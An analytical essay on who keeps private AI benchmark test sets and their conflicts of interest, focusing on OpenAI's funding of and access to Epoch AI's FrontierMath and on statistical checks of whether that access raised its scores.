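# Who keeps private AI test sets, and their conflicts of interest

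## Private test sets and the bodies that keep them

Researchers measure what an AI model can do by giving it a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a fixed method of scoring the answers. Most well-known benchmarks are public, so anyone can download the questions and usually the answers too. With a private test set, the owner withholds the questions, answers or tasks so that nobody can train a model on them. The custodian is the body that stores the set, decides who sees it and, usually, runs the test and reports the score. It may be a nonprofit, a prize organiser, a company or a government institute. It may even be a developer, meaning a company that builds AI models, whose own models are tested on the set.

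Custodians keep test sets private because publishing a test tends to spoil it. Developers train language models on nearly all the text they can collect, and *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) calls it "nearly inevitable" that this text will include published test questions. When a model trains on test questions or answers, which is called contamination, its score overstates its ability.

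Leaked test questions can raise a model's score substantially. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), researchers gave four public base models (models fresh from the first, general stage of training) a few solved examples and one test question, then let them keep generating text past the answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, wrote out the test's next questions in their original order, with the correct answers and, in one case, the original typo. Counting only complete matches of question and answer, it reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a standard programming test, and 85% of OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. The researchers then rescored all four models with every leaked item marked wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which took it from first of the four to last, while DeepSeek's model lost only 1.5 points. The lower score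 probably understates ERNIE's ability, since it might well have solved some of the leaked questions unaided. But the original scores alone could not have shown which models had memorized the questions and which could solve them.

Keeping test questions private is the obvious remedy for contamination, but only a partial one. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) lists five ways for information about an answer to reach a model. The training data may contain the test item itself, the documents it was based on, later news of how a predicted event turned out, or enough similar questions for the model to learn the pattern. The model may also find the answer during the test, for instance on the web. The paper argues that a private test set closes only the route through the item itself. For example, a secret genomics test that draws on published case reports is of little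 use if the model was trained on those reports. The claim seems slightly too strong, because keeping questions private can also stop a model from finding them online during the test. In *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a write-up of results on a set of very hard mathematics problems, the research nonprofit Epoch AI explains that it could let models search the web because the problems were not available there.

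Outsiders can't check a private test for themselves. Anyone who doubts a score on a public test can rerun it, read the questions and look for mistakes in the answer key, but on a private test they have to take the custodian's word. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) argues that private benchmarks "shift epistemic authority to the curator", because the curator alone controls access, updates and scoring. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) proposes a compromise in which the content stays secret but the curator publishes the design, meaning what the test measures and the evidence that it does so. The public would then have less to take on trust, but still couldn't check the questions, which can be bad even if the design is sound.

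A custodian has a conflict of interest when a tie, financial or other, gives it a reason to favour an outcome, whether or not it acts on that reason. Medicine has argued about this for much longer than AI has. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, which deals with doctors, researchers and drug companies, concludes that a conflict exists "whether or not a particular individual or institution is actually influenced". It reasons that outsiders can rarely establish a motive, and that the damage may be done before anyone competent has judged the decision itself. It is therefore sensible to assess the situation rather than the person's character.

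That argument is stronger for private test sets, because the people who rely on a score can't see the questions behind it. Pointing out a custodian's conflict of interest doesn't mean accusing it of cheating, but the custodian can't settle the concern by saying it would never be influenced.

### The life of a test question

Quite a few people see a hard mathematics problem like those in FrontierMath between the contract and the archive.

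Expert questions for a private test set are expensive, and whoever pays for them can bargain for ownership, access to the questions, and a say in when the deal becomes public. OpenAI obtained all three with FrontierMath, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI owns the 300 problems it commissioned and has most of the solutions, and Epoch AI needed permission from OpenAI before disclosing OpenAI's involvement.

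A specialist then writes the problem. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reports that more than 60 mathematicians contributed to the benchmark. Each problem had to be new and unpublished, with an answer that a computer could check and less than a 1% chance of a lucky guess. The writer knows the question and the answer, and so does anyone who sees a draft, including the developer of any commercial chatbot the writer tries it on.

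Whoever picks the questions can also bias the results, even unintentionally and without changing any answers. Wohnig and colleagues give the example of Humanity's Last Exam, a broad collection of expert questions. Its organisers kept only questions that five chosen models had all failed, which puts those five at a disadvantage against models that weren't used in the selection.

Reviewers check the problem next. If they miss an error, a model's correct answer can be marked wrong. In 2024 a second review of a random sample of FrontierMath problems found errors in about 1 in 20. By June 2026, according to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, Epoch AI had addressed errors in 42% of the set (147 of 350 problems, either corrected or dropped). Only a dozen problems were public, so a sceptic who could read only those could not have found most of the errors.

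While the problem is in storage, the custodian's staff and anyone authorized by the contract can see it. If the contract gives access to the developer that paid for the test set, the custodian can still withhold the solutions, and sometimes the questions, for part of the set, called a held-out subset. In the original version of FrontierMath's hardest tier, Epoch AI held out 20 of the 48 unpublished problems.

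Testing a commercial model usually exposes the questions to its developer, because the model normally runs on the developer's servers, which receive the full text of every question and can log it. Human exam candidates, by contrast, forget most of what they read, as Truong and colleagues point out in a comparison with the American SAT. The ARC Prize Foundation, which organises the ARC-AGI puzzles, acknowledges the risk in its testing policy, *ARC Prize Verified*. It calls the unpublished tasks it sends to developers' servers "semi-private" because they may leak slowly. It also requires zero data retention, an agreement that the developer will not store the tester's prompts or the model's outputs. The foundation admits that some leakage remains possible. It is also hard for outsiders to check that a developer has kept the agreement.

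Evaluators can show the developer less. For the test described in *AI co-mathematician* (2026), Epoch AI itself typed the problems into Google's system, and the developers saw neither the problems nor the workspaces. A more ambitious pilot ran a Google DeepMind model and the evaluators' questions together inside sealed computing environments. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google DeepMind could not see the questions, and the evaluators could not see the model's weights (the numbers that make it up).

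A model's score also depends on the harness, the software that sets its tools, memory and limits during a test. In FrontierMath's standard harness, a model can run Python code, and the run ends at a million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Google's AI co-mathematician solved 48% of FrontierMath's hardest tier, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model inside it, solved 19%. That gap comes from an elaborate system of parallel attempts and reviews, a much bigger change than a custodian would make by adjusting a setting. Still, whoever picks the harness has some influence over the score, and so does a developer whose advice the custodian takes. The ARC Prize Foundation uses two harnesses for its newest test, one of which has features that the developers designed, and labels the results separately.

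A custodian can also shape what the public believes without changing any scores, by delaying a result until a convenient time or leaving it out. The ARC Prize Foundation commits to publishing results within 30 days of a model's release, or within 30 days of finishing the test if the model is already out, and sponsors cannot impose a longer delay. Developers can also publish selectively. Meta reportedly tested 27 versions of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous models, and published only the strongest.

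Test questions should eventually be retired. The ARC Prize Foundation releases a new version of its benchmark roughly every year, because by then the old tasks have passed through many developers' servers. Wohnig and colleagues propose replacing a fixed share of questions every round and releasing the old ones so that outsiders can inspect them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which has long tested face-recognition software on secret images, often keeps them secret even after the test is over. This allows the images to be reused, but it also delays any outside check of them indefinitely.

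Hazard tests measure abilities that could cause serious harm, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. A second reason to keep these tests secret is that the questions themselves may be dangerous, since a well-made one can show a reader what to try. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, gives priority to chemical and biological misuse and to offensive cyber abilities, where a leak could help someone cause harm as well as make scores unreliable.

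### Who the custodians are

The organizations that keep private test sets have little else in common. One of them, Scale AI, sells training data to developers and also ranks their models on its private SEAL leaderboards. Its customers include OpenAI and Cohere, according to *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (ICLR Blogposts).

| Type of custodian | Example | What it holds | Who pays it |
|---|---|---|---|
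| Nonprofit evaluator | Epoch AI | FrontierMath: 338 problems, 12 of them public | For FrontierMath, mainly OpenAI |
| Prize organiser | ARC Prize Foundation | Semi-private and private ARC-AGI tasks | Individuals, foundations and developers, through donations |
| Company with a private leaderboard | Scale AI | SEAL test sets in coding, mathematics and other fields | Customers, including developers it ranks |
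| Government institute | UK AISI | Hazard tests, among others | The British government |
| Developer itself | OpenAI | Most of the FrontierMath problems it commissioned, with solutions | Itself |

The last two rows each represent a larger group. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) includes guidance for outside evaluators, has ten members, including Kenya and the European Union. Developers commonly test their own models. Their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, describes outside assessment as a way to confirm the resulting claims where appropriate.

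### From an interest to a score

A conflict of interest can affect a score in four ways: through early access to the questions, the custodian's dependence on the tested company's money, commercial ties outside testing, and the custodian's discretion over how it runs and reports the test.

Early access to the test questions can help a developer raise its score even if the custodian is honest. Training on the questions would be cheating, but the developer could instead write thousands of similar problems and train on those, or try several versions of a model on the test and release the one that does best. Neither method puts a test question into the training data, and both can lift the score above that of a rival without early access.

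If a developer covers much of a custodian's budget, the custodian could lose its next grant by reporting an embarrassing score. Developers can also give in-kind support, meaning free model access, usage credits or computing instead of money. This is worth a good deal when one run can cost thousands of dollars (the ARC Prize Foundation caps its own runs at $10,000). An evaluator that wants to test a developer's next model also depends on being invited. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1, an independence standard from a group of outside evaluators, cannot deal with that pressure.

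Scale AI's sales of training data are one commercial tie outside testing, but many ties are more personal, such as a job offer, a recent consulting contract or a relative's shares. AEF-1's checklist includes a question about whether evaluation staff simultaneously work for the company under test or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman found an assessment of Anthropic in which the answer was "No" although one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job. A tie to a competitor can also bias an assessor towards a lower score. Anthropic invested in the research company Goodfire in 2025, and in November 2026 OpenAI announced Goodfire as an assessor of OpenAI's work. Neither case is evidence that anyone biased a result, but a question about current employment doesn't cover either tie.

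Money and commercial ties can change a score only if the custodian has discretion over the test. The custodian usually decides which models to test, which harness to use, how many attempts to allow, whether a disputed answer counts, and when to publish. Each choice may be defensible on its own, and outsiders seldom see the alternatives. Fixing these choices in advance leaves the custodian less room to favour anyone, even if it wants to. Early access is harder to address this way, because a developer that has already read the questions keeps that knowledge whatever the rules for running or reporting the test.

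## Who paid for, owned and saw the FrontierMath problems

OpenAI had early access to FrontierMath. When it announced a record score on the benchmark in December 2024, hardly anyone outside OpenAI and Epoch AI knew that OpenAI owned the problems and had most of the answers. Epoch AI published the main terms of its deal with OpenAI a month later, after a public dispute, so outsiders can examine this case in unusual detail.

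### From the pilot to the o3 announcement

Nat Friedman, a technology investor and former head of GitHub, paid for a pilot of the benchmark. For the full version, Epoch AI approached several possible funders before it agreed terms with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and supplied both money and technical expertise. Epoch AI's *Funders*, a list of its donors and clients, includes this commission but not its price. One outside estimate, based on Epoch AI's job adverts, put the cost between $400,000 and $2 million, assuming about 1,000 problems rather than 300.

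The mathematicians who wrote the problems signed non-disclosure agreements, and Epoch AI told them not to discuss the problems by email or write them up in online editors. According to the complaint that later started the dispute, most of them took this to mean that only Epoch AI would use their work. The public had a similar impression. When FrontierMath launched in November 2024, Ars Technica reported that the problems stayed unpublished so that AI companies couldn't train on them.

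The first four versions of the paper that introduced the benchmark didn't mention OpenAI. Epoch AI had asked OpenAI before the launch for permission to disclose OpenAI's role, but OpenAI agreed only shortly before it announced its o3 model on 20 December. OpenAI said that o3 had solved 25.2% of FrontierMath, when no earlier model had solved more than 2%. OpenAI ran that test in-house, without Epoch AI's involvement, possibly on an early version of the set with 180 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*.

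On the same day, Epoch AI posted a fifth version of its paper. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* quotes a footnote in that version thanking OpenAI "for their support in creating the benchmark". A careful reader could now learn that OpenAI had helped in some way. Epoch AI still hadn't disclosed who owned the problems or who had the solutions, which a reader would need to know to judge the 25% score.

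The score was also hard to interpret because the problems varied in difficulty. *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that about a quarter of them were at the level of olympiads, the hardest school competitions, and that OpenAI didn't break down its result by difficulty. FrontierMath's reputation rested on the hardest quarter. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, later wrote that about 40% of the problems models had solved came from the easiest tier, 50% from the middle tier and 10% from the hardest.

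### The complaint and the answers

In January 2025 a contractor for Epoch AI complained on LessWrong that the mathematicians hadn't known who was paying, and that Epoch AI hadn't told them even after the o3 announcement. The contractor also repeated a second-hand claim that OpenAI had the answers and used them for validation, which means checking a model's performance during development.

Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch AI and then its associate director, apologized in the comments. "We should have pushed harder for the ability to be transparent," Besiroglu wrote, particularly with the mathematicians. In the same reply, Besiroglu confirmed that OpenAI had a large share of the problems and solutions, and revealed that OpenAI had only verbally promised not to train models on them. Readers immediately urged Epoch AI to get the promise in writing. One of the contributing mathematicians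 answered that a written promise wouldn't be very reassuring either, since it was unclear how anyone could check whether OpenAI kept it, and people often train on test data without noticing. A written promise would at least have given OpenAI more to lose if a whistleblower later showed that the company had broken it.

In a Reddit comment that the economist Paul Romer quotes, Glazer thought o3's score was "legit", meaning that OpenAI hadn't trained on the problems, and saw no incentive for OpenAI to lie about it. But Epoch AI could not vouch for the score until it had tested o3 on problems OpenAI had never seen.

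Carina Hong, then a doctoral student in mathematics at Stanford, wrote on X that six mathematicians who had contributed significantly to FrontierMath hadn't known that OpenAI would have exclusive access, and that most of them were not sure they would have taken part if they had known. The six were less than a tenth of the contributors, and people with a grievance are more likely to talk. Another contributor, commenting on *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle*, wasn't told who the sponsor was but worked out early on that an AI company was paying and that it was probably OpenAI. This person drafted an email pulling out but never sent it, and in hindsight was glad to have stayed.

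Meyer (2025), in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, reported on 21 January that OpenAI had not yet answered a question about whether it used its access to the FrontierMath problems when training o3. The headline quotes Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic of the AI industry, who wanted OpenAI to disclose the business arrangement and whether it had trained on the material even indirectly.

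Nat McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, answered within days, and a user called bruce collected the replies on the Effective Altruism Forum. McAleese said OpenAI had not trained on FrontierMath or on anything derived from it or aimed at it. He also said that OpenAI downloaded the problems long after freezing o3's training data, and that it looked at o3's results only after choosing which version of the model to announce. Outsiders cannot check these claims, which apply only to o1 and o3.

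### What the contract allowed

Epoch AI's clarification, also from late January, set out who could do what with the 300 problems.

| | OpenAI | Epoch AI | Other developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | All 300 problems | None | None |
| Problem statements | All 300 | All 300 | Only with OpenAI's written permission |
| Solutions | All except those to 50 held-out problems | All 300 | Only with OpenAI's written permission |
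| Testing | Could run the test itself | Could test any model and publish the score | Relied on Epoch AI to run the test |

One of these terms left Epoch AI free to test any model and publish the result, so OpenAI couldn't use the contract to suppress a rival's good score or a bad score of its own. Critics of the deal tended to give this term too little credit, since many sponsors would have asked for a veto.

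The terms on access are much worse, because Epoch AI needed OpenAI's written consent to offer Google or Anthropic the same problems. Epoch AI describes OpenAI's ownership as typical of commissioned work. That would be true of a private consulting job, but FrontierMath was a public measure on which OpenAI's competitors also wanted to do well.

Oddly, the written contract required Epoch AI to keep quiet about OpenAI's role until OpenAI agreed otherwise, but OpenAI's promise not to train on the test was only verbal. A verbal promise can still be binding, but its limits are hard to establish afterwards. Nobody outside the two organizations knows, for instance, whether this one covered using the test for validation, or whether anyone raised the question.

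### Statements that do not fit together

Epoch AI's staff gave different accounts of the deal at different times, and three of the differences matter.

Besiroglu's reply on LessWrong described a held-out subset, "unseen-by-OpenAI", as if it already existed, saying that it "enables us to independently verify model capabilities". But Glazer wrote at about the same time that Epoch AI was still developing it, and the clarification a few days later described a 50-problem set that Epoch AI was "finalizing". Epoch AI therefore had no finished held-out subset to check o3's score against when OpenAI announced it. "Unseen" was also wrong, because OpenAI was to receive the statements of those 50 problems and only the solutions would stay with Epoch AI.

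It is also unclear who paid for the subset. On the day of the o3 announcement, Besiroglu wrote on Twitter that it was independently funded. According to the clarification, OpenAI owned these problems too, because it had commissioned them. Both could be true if another donor paid for work that then belonged to OpenAI, but that would be a strange use of a donation. Epoch AI's list of its larger donations includes $70,000 from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving for "FrontierMath Benchmark Improvements", dated March 2025, three months after the tweet. The list doesn't prove the tweet wrong, because it leaves out donations below $70,000 and a general grant could have covered the work.

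The third difference concerns what Epoch AI was allowed to tell its contributors. Besiroglu first wrote that the contract "specifically prevented" Epoch AI from disclosing the source of the funding. The clarification added that Epoch AI had always been free to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. Both statements can be true if the contract banned only naming the company, and Besiroglu did say that Epoch AI had told some mathematicians about funding from an AI lab without naming it. But Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, wrote in *What is Epoch?* (2025) that Epoch AI had disclosed "the OpenAI funding relationship" to the contributors who explicitly asked. Either some of them did hear the name, or Sevilla was writing loosely. Either way, the contract can explain why Epoch AI didn't tell its mathematicians that OpenAI was paying, but not why most of them never heard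 that any AI company was.

In all three cases, the earlier statement made Epoch AI look better than the later one did. This doesn't necessarily mean that anyone intended to mislead. Epoch AI was small, and the people who recruited mathematicians may not have been the ones who negotiated with OpenAI. But outsiders could judge the secret test's safeguards only by these statements.

### How access helps without training

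Much of the argument in January 2025 was about whether OpenAI had trained on the problems. Even OpenAI's critics mostly doubted that it had. They worried more about the other ways a developer can use its own copy of a hard test.

The simplest use, announcing the best of several versions of a model, can add a few points to the reported score. Suppose a developer runs ten versions on 180 problems, and each version has a 25% chance of solving any given problem. Chance alone will spread the scores by about three percentage points in either direction, and the best version will score about 30% on average. Announcing that score would overstate the model's ability by about five points. In practice the effect would be smaller, because versions of the same model tend to solve the same problems. It couldn't plausibly explain most of o3's jump from 2% to 25%.

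A more valuable use comes earlier in development. Researchers improve models largely by trying many changes to the training method and keeping the ones that work, which requires a test hard enough to show a difference. If Epoch AI alone held FrontierMath and tested only finished models, a developer would get one score per release, too late to improve that model. With its own copy, the developer can run the test at any time, including on the small trial models it uses to settle most of its design choices. Improvements found this way may be real, and the resulting score accurate. But OpenAI would have had a research tool that its rivals lacked, and contributors who didn't want to speed up AI development would have helped to build it.

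*Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* suggests a third use for the problems, which is testing a model that grades each step of a solution. Some reasoning models rely on such a grader, and the developer has to check that it works on difficult mathematics. Problems with expert solutions would be good for this. The post says that a promise not to train on the problems would not have ruled out this use, but it doesn't claim that OpenAI used FrontierMath this way.

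A commenter on the post replied that the advantage was small, because OpenAI could have set aside some of its own training data for these checks or hired mathematicians directly, which would have taken only a little time. I find this partly convincing as an objection to the worry about capabilities, since a company of OpenAI's size could certainly have bought 300 hard problems.

OpenAI could not so easily have bought a respected nonprofit's name on the benchmark, or the work of mathematicians who would have turned the company down.

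### Defences of the deal

Nobody has produced evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems, but outsiders would struggle to find such evidence if it existed, so its absence is only weak evidence that OpenAI didn't. The timing is somewhat stronger evidence, because Epoch AI was still collecting problems in the autumn of 2024 and OpenAI announced o3 that December, which left few weeks for the problems to influence the model. That argument doesn't apply to OpenAI's later models. However, when Epoch AI released a corrected version of the benchmark in June 2026, a model from Anthropic had the top score, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). OpenAI's exclusive access therefore didn't guarantee it the lead, though it may still have helped.

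Glazer argued that OpenAI had nothing to gain from a false score. A developer needs tests its models haven't trained on to know whether its research is working, so training on one would ruin an expensive tool. Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, called this naive. Scientists have a reason to be honest, Romer argued, because being caught lying ends their careers, but a company racing to dominate a market only needs a lie to last until it is too far ahead for customers to leave.

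Romer shows that a motive to cheat could exist, but not that OpenAI acted on it. Glazer's argument gives good reason to doubt that OpenAI deliberately trained on the answers, since that would make the test useless to the company, but weaker reason to doubt that OpenAI used the test frequently during development, since researchers get something valuable from each run and the test loses its worth only gradually.

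Romer also argued that withholding the solutions to the 50 held-out problems protected nothing, because if Epoch AI could find mathematicians to solve them, OpenAI could pay others to do the same. The cost would certainly not have stopped OpenAI. Epoch AI says a typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days, so solving 50 would take one expert months at most. But withholding the solutions does give some protection. It prevents accidental training on them, and it stops a developer from scoring its models on those problems automatically unless it first works out the answers. To get around this, a company would have to decide to cheat and involve other people in it.

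Epoch AI later tested OpenAI's models itself and published the results, as the contract allowed. Romer had wrongly predicted that OpenAI would never let Epoch AI assess o3 independently.

The best defence of taking OpenAI's money is that FrontierMath might not have existed without it, at least not at that size. Hundreds of new research-level problems are expensive, and Epoch AI had approached other funders first. But needing a sponsor doesn't explain why the sponsor had to be secret or why it needed the solutions. Epoch AI more or less conceded the point about secrecy when Besiroglu wrote that openness with the mathematicians should have been a non-negotiable part of the agreement. It is not known whether OpenAI would have paid for a test it couldn't see.

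### Access and disclosure since 2025

Sevilla conceded the second point in June 2025, writing that OpenAI being the only AI company with access had "diminished confidence in FrontierMath results for OpenAI models". For future benchmarks, Epoch AI promised to keep ownership, give AI companies equitable access, tell every contributor who was paying and name the funders on release. These promises did not apply retroactively to FrontierMath, nor did they cover Tier 4, its hardest tier, which Epoch AI was about to launch. OpenAI had commissioned that tier too and would again be the only AI company with access.

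Epoch AI now discloses the arrangement on the pages where it publishes the scores. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the page for the corrected version of June 2026, states that OpenAI funded the benchmark and "has exclusive access to a subset" of it, and links to a conflict of interest statement. The page for the old version has the same wording, so the correction didn't end OpenAI's exclusive access. The word "subset" understates what OpenAI received under the January 2025 terms. OpenAI also paid Epoch AI for a FrontierMath data audit in 2026.

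People who come across a FrontierMath score elsewhere may not see the disclosure. Epoch AI's overview page, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, mentions only that OpenAI supports the project. The newsletter item that announced the new scores in June 2026 did not mention OpenAI's funding.

Epoch AI has also become more open about other payments. In 2025, xAI paid it to test the model Grok 4 and supplied computing credits. Epoch AI disclosed both next to the results, and said it had signed no non-disclosure agreement and would publish whatever it found. It published an unflattering score of 2% for Grok 4 on Tier 4, although technical failures affected 8 of the 48 problems.

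FrontierMath: Open Problems is the clearest break with the old terms. It collects problems that no mathematician had solved when Epoch AI selected them. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organization, funded the pilot, and Epoch AI disclosed this at the top of the announcement. Anyone can read the problems, and there is no answer key to leak. Epoch AI keeps only the verifiers private, which are programs that check whether a proposed solution works, and sells access to them. It has promised to grant access "uniformly, and not exclusively to any entity". If a verifier accepts a solution, the buyer must tell Epoch AI and the mathematician who contributed the problem.

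A developer with a verifier can still check its models' attempts as often as it likes, which gives it a research advantage, but any rival can now buy the same access. No rival had done so when the full benchmark launched in July 2026. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* names OpenAI as the only buyer so far and stresses that Epoch AI developed the benchmark independently and is its sole owner. These terms address exclusivity and ownership, but OpenAI is still a paying customer of the organization that tests its models.

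Epoch AI had no privileged access to sell for its next mathematics benchmark, because the problems were public. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, along with the code for running the test. A model has to write its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, so anyone can verify a solution without trusting Epoch AI or the developer. In the first official run, a version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and the four other models solved none. OpenAI had not yet released that version, and Epoch AI could test it only because OpenAI had provided it early.

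## Checking whether a funder's access raised its scores

Because OpenAI doesn't have every FrontierMath solution, Epoch AI can check whether access to the rest raised OpenAI's scores. It runs a finished OpenAI model on the whole benchmark and compares the model's score on the shared problems, which OpenAI has in full, with its score on the held-out subset, whose solutions OpenAI doesn't have. A model that memorized answers in training should do better on the shared problems. This check doesn't require OpenAI to reveal anything about its training data.

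Rewording the questions and seeing whether the score drops would be easier, but it would probably miss most of the effect of access. *CleanScore* (2026) deliberately trained four models on some of a test's questions. Their scores on those questions rose 25 points more than on the rest with the original wording, and 19 points more with paraphrases the models had never seen. Rewording would therefore have exposed only about 6 of the 25 points.

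Comparing shared with held-out problems avoids this, but only if the two groups are equally hard. Drawing the held-out subset at random would make them equal on average. Epoch AI probably couldn't have done that for the original 300 problems, because it was still finalizing the subset in January 2025, when OpenAI already had many of the solutions. Even a small difference in the mix of easy and hard problems could affect scores. In Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, Google's model solved about half of the problems in the easiest tier and fewer in each harder one. If the held-out subset contained more hard problems, every model would do worse on it, whether or not its developer had access to the shared problems.

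The check also detects only gains limited to the shared problems. If OpenAI used FrontierMath to choose between training methods, the better method would raise the model's score on both groups of problems, and the gap between them would stay the same.

### The published scores

Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI has all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3, the main part of the benchmark, and the solutions to 237 of them. In Tier 4, OpenAI has 28 of the 48 private problems, with their solutions, and has not seen the other 20. Tier 4 is the cleaner comparison because OpenAI could still have used the 53 questions in Tiers 1–3 that it has without solutions.

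Epoch AI has published split results for three OpenAI models. The counts for GPT-5.4 Pro in this table follow from the percentages it gave.

| Model and tier | Shared problems solved | Held-out problems solved | Shared minus held-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 123 of 237 (52%) | 22 of 53 (42%) | +10 points |
| GPT-5 Pro, Tier 4, two runs combined | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) | −14 points |
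| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | −32 points |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) | −30 points |

Only the first row shows the pattern that would worry a sceptic, a higher score on the problems OpenAI had access to. In Tier 4, all three models did better on the problems OpenAI had never seen. Epoch AI says neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's gaps is statistically significant, and its *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* concludes from GPT-5.2 Pro's result that there is "no evidence of over-fitting". Both statements are defensible but weaker than they sound.

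### How large a boost the check could find

If access made no difference on Tiers 1–3 and the two groups were equally hard, with the model solving about half of each, the scores would still differ somewhat by luck, because 53 problems is a small sample. The standard error measures the typical size of that difference. It is the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 × (1/237 + 1/53), or about 7.6 percentage points.

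A gap is conventionally called statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. For FrontierMath, that requires a gap of 1.96 standard errors, or about 15 points. But a true gap of exactly 15 points would be detected only half the time, because chance is as likely to shrink the measured gap as to enlarge it. To be detected 80% of the time, the true gap must be 2.8 standard errors, or about 21 points. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) uses the same 2.8 multiplier to calculate its own smallest detectable effect.

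GPT-5.4 Pro's gap was 10.4 points, or 1.4 standard errors. Chance would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 17% of the time, so the result is not significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 points in favour of the held-out problems to 25 points in favour of the shared ones, so the data are compatible with both no effect and a very large one. If access had raised the score on the shared problems by 10 points, this check would have detected it only about one time in four.

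A 10-point boost would matter. If access caused the whole gap, GPT-5.4 Pro would have scored about 42% on Tiers 1–3 without that access, rather than 50%.

Experiments with deliberate leaks suggest that an effect of this size is realistic. *LeakScale* (2026) exposed models to some tasks but not to matched ones, and measured the difference across 589,824 generated answers. Exposure raised scores by 3.2 to 10.7 points. The FrontierMath check would usually miss effects of that size, though it would probably catch one like the 25 points in *CleanScore*. Neither experiment closely matches a developer training a leading model on research mathematics, so these figures are only a rough guide to what OpenAI could have gained.

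A larger held-out subset would have helped, but even with the 290 problems split equally, the smallest detectable gap would still be about 16 points. To detect a 10-point effect four times in five, Epoch AI would need nearly 400 problems in each group, or nearly 800 in total, which is more than twice the size of the whole benchmark. Running the model many times would average out the luck of a single attempt, but the 53 held-out problems might still happen to be harder than the rest.

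### Why the Tier 4 result points the other way

GPT-5.4 Pro solved 7 of the 28 shared problems in Tier 4 (25%) and 11 of the 20 held-out ones (55%), a gap of 30 points. Its overall rate was 18 of 48, or 37.5%, so the standard error of the gap is the square root of 0.375 × 0.625 × (1/28 + 1/20), or about 14 points. The gap is 2.1 times that. A simple z-test, which assumes that chance variation follows a bell curve, gives a p-value of about 0.03, so chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 3% of the time.

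The bell curve is a rough approximation with so few problems. Fisher's exact test counts the ways in which 18 solved problems could fall among 28 shared and 20 held-out ones. By chance, eleven or more would land in the held-out subset 3.5% of the time, and outcomes at least as unlikely in the other direction add 3.3%, for a p-value of about 0.07. The difference is therefore not significant under Fisher's test, as Epoch AI reported, but it is significant under the bell-curve test. Fisher's test is safer for small samples, though it tends to give p-values that are too high, and a result just below 0.05 should not be treated very differently from one just above it.

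GPT-5.2 Pro's earlier result is less ambiguous. It solved 5 shared problems and 10 held-out ones, and Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.03. The two results aren't independent, since successive models from one company tend to solve the same problems. Access to a problem shouldn't make a model worse at it. Apart from chance, the most likely explanation is that the held-out problems in Tier 4 are easier than the shared ones.

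If the held-out problems are easier, a lower score on the shared problems doesn't show that OpenAI gained nothing from its access. Suppose a model without any access would have solved 15% of the shared problems and 55% of the held-out ones. If access then raised its score on the shared problems by 10 points, to 25%, its results would match those Epoch AI reported for GPT-5.4 Pro. There is no evidence that this happened, but the comparison can't rule it out because it doesn't measure how hard each group is for a model whose developer had seen neither.

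### Comparing OpenAI's gap with its rivals' gaps

Models from Google, Anthropic and xAI could supply that measure, since none of those companies had access. Let S be a model's score on the shared problems and H its score on the held-out ones. The quantity to estimate is

(S − H for OpenAI's model) − (S − H for a rival's model).

If the held-out problems are easier, both models do better on them, and comparing the models' gaps cancels out the difference in difficulty. In the hypothetical case above, the rival's gap would be −40 points and OpenAI's −30, which would reveal the 10-point boost.

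The rivals have to be about as capable as the OpenAI model, because a model that solves almost nothing has a gap near zero however much the difficulty differs. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* describes this problem in a larger comparison of 69 models, where the only uncontaminated ones were a few old, weak systems. The estimated effect of contamination was positive or negative depending on how the researchers averaged it. It became stable only when they chose a benchmark for which the uncontaminated and contaminated models overlapped in ability.

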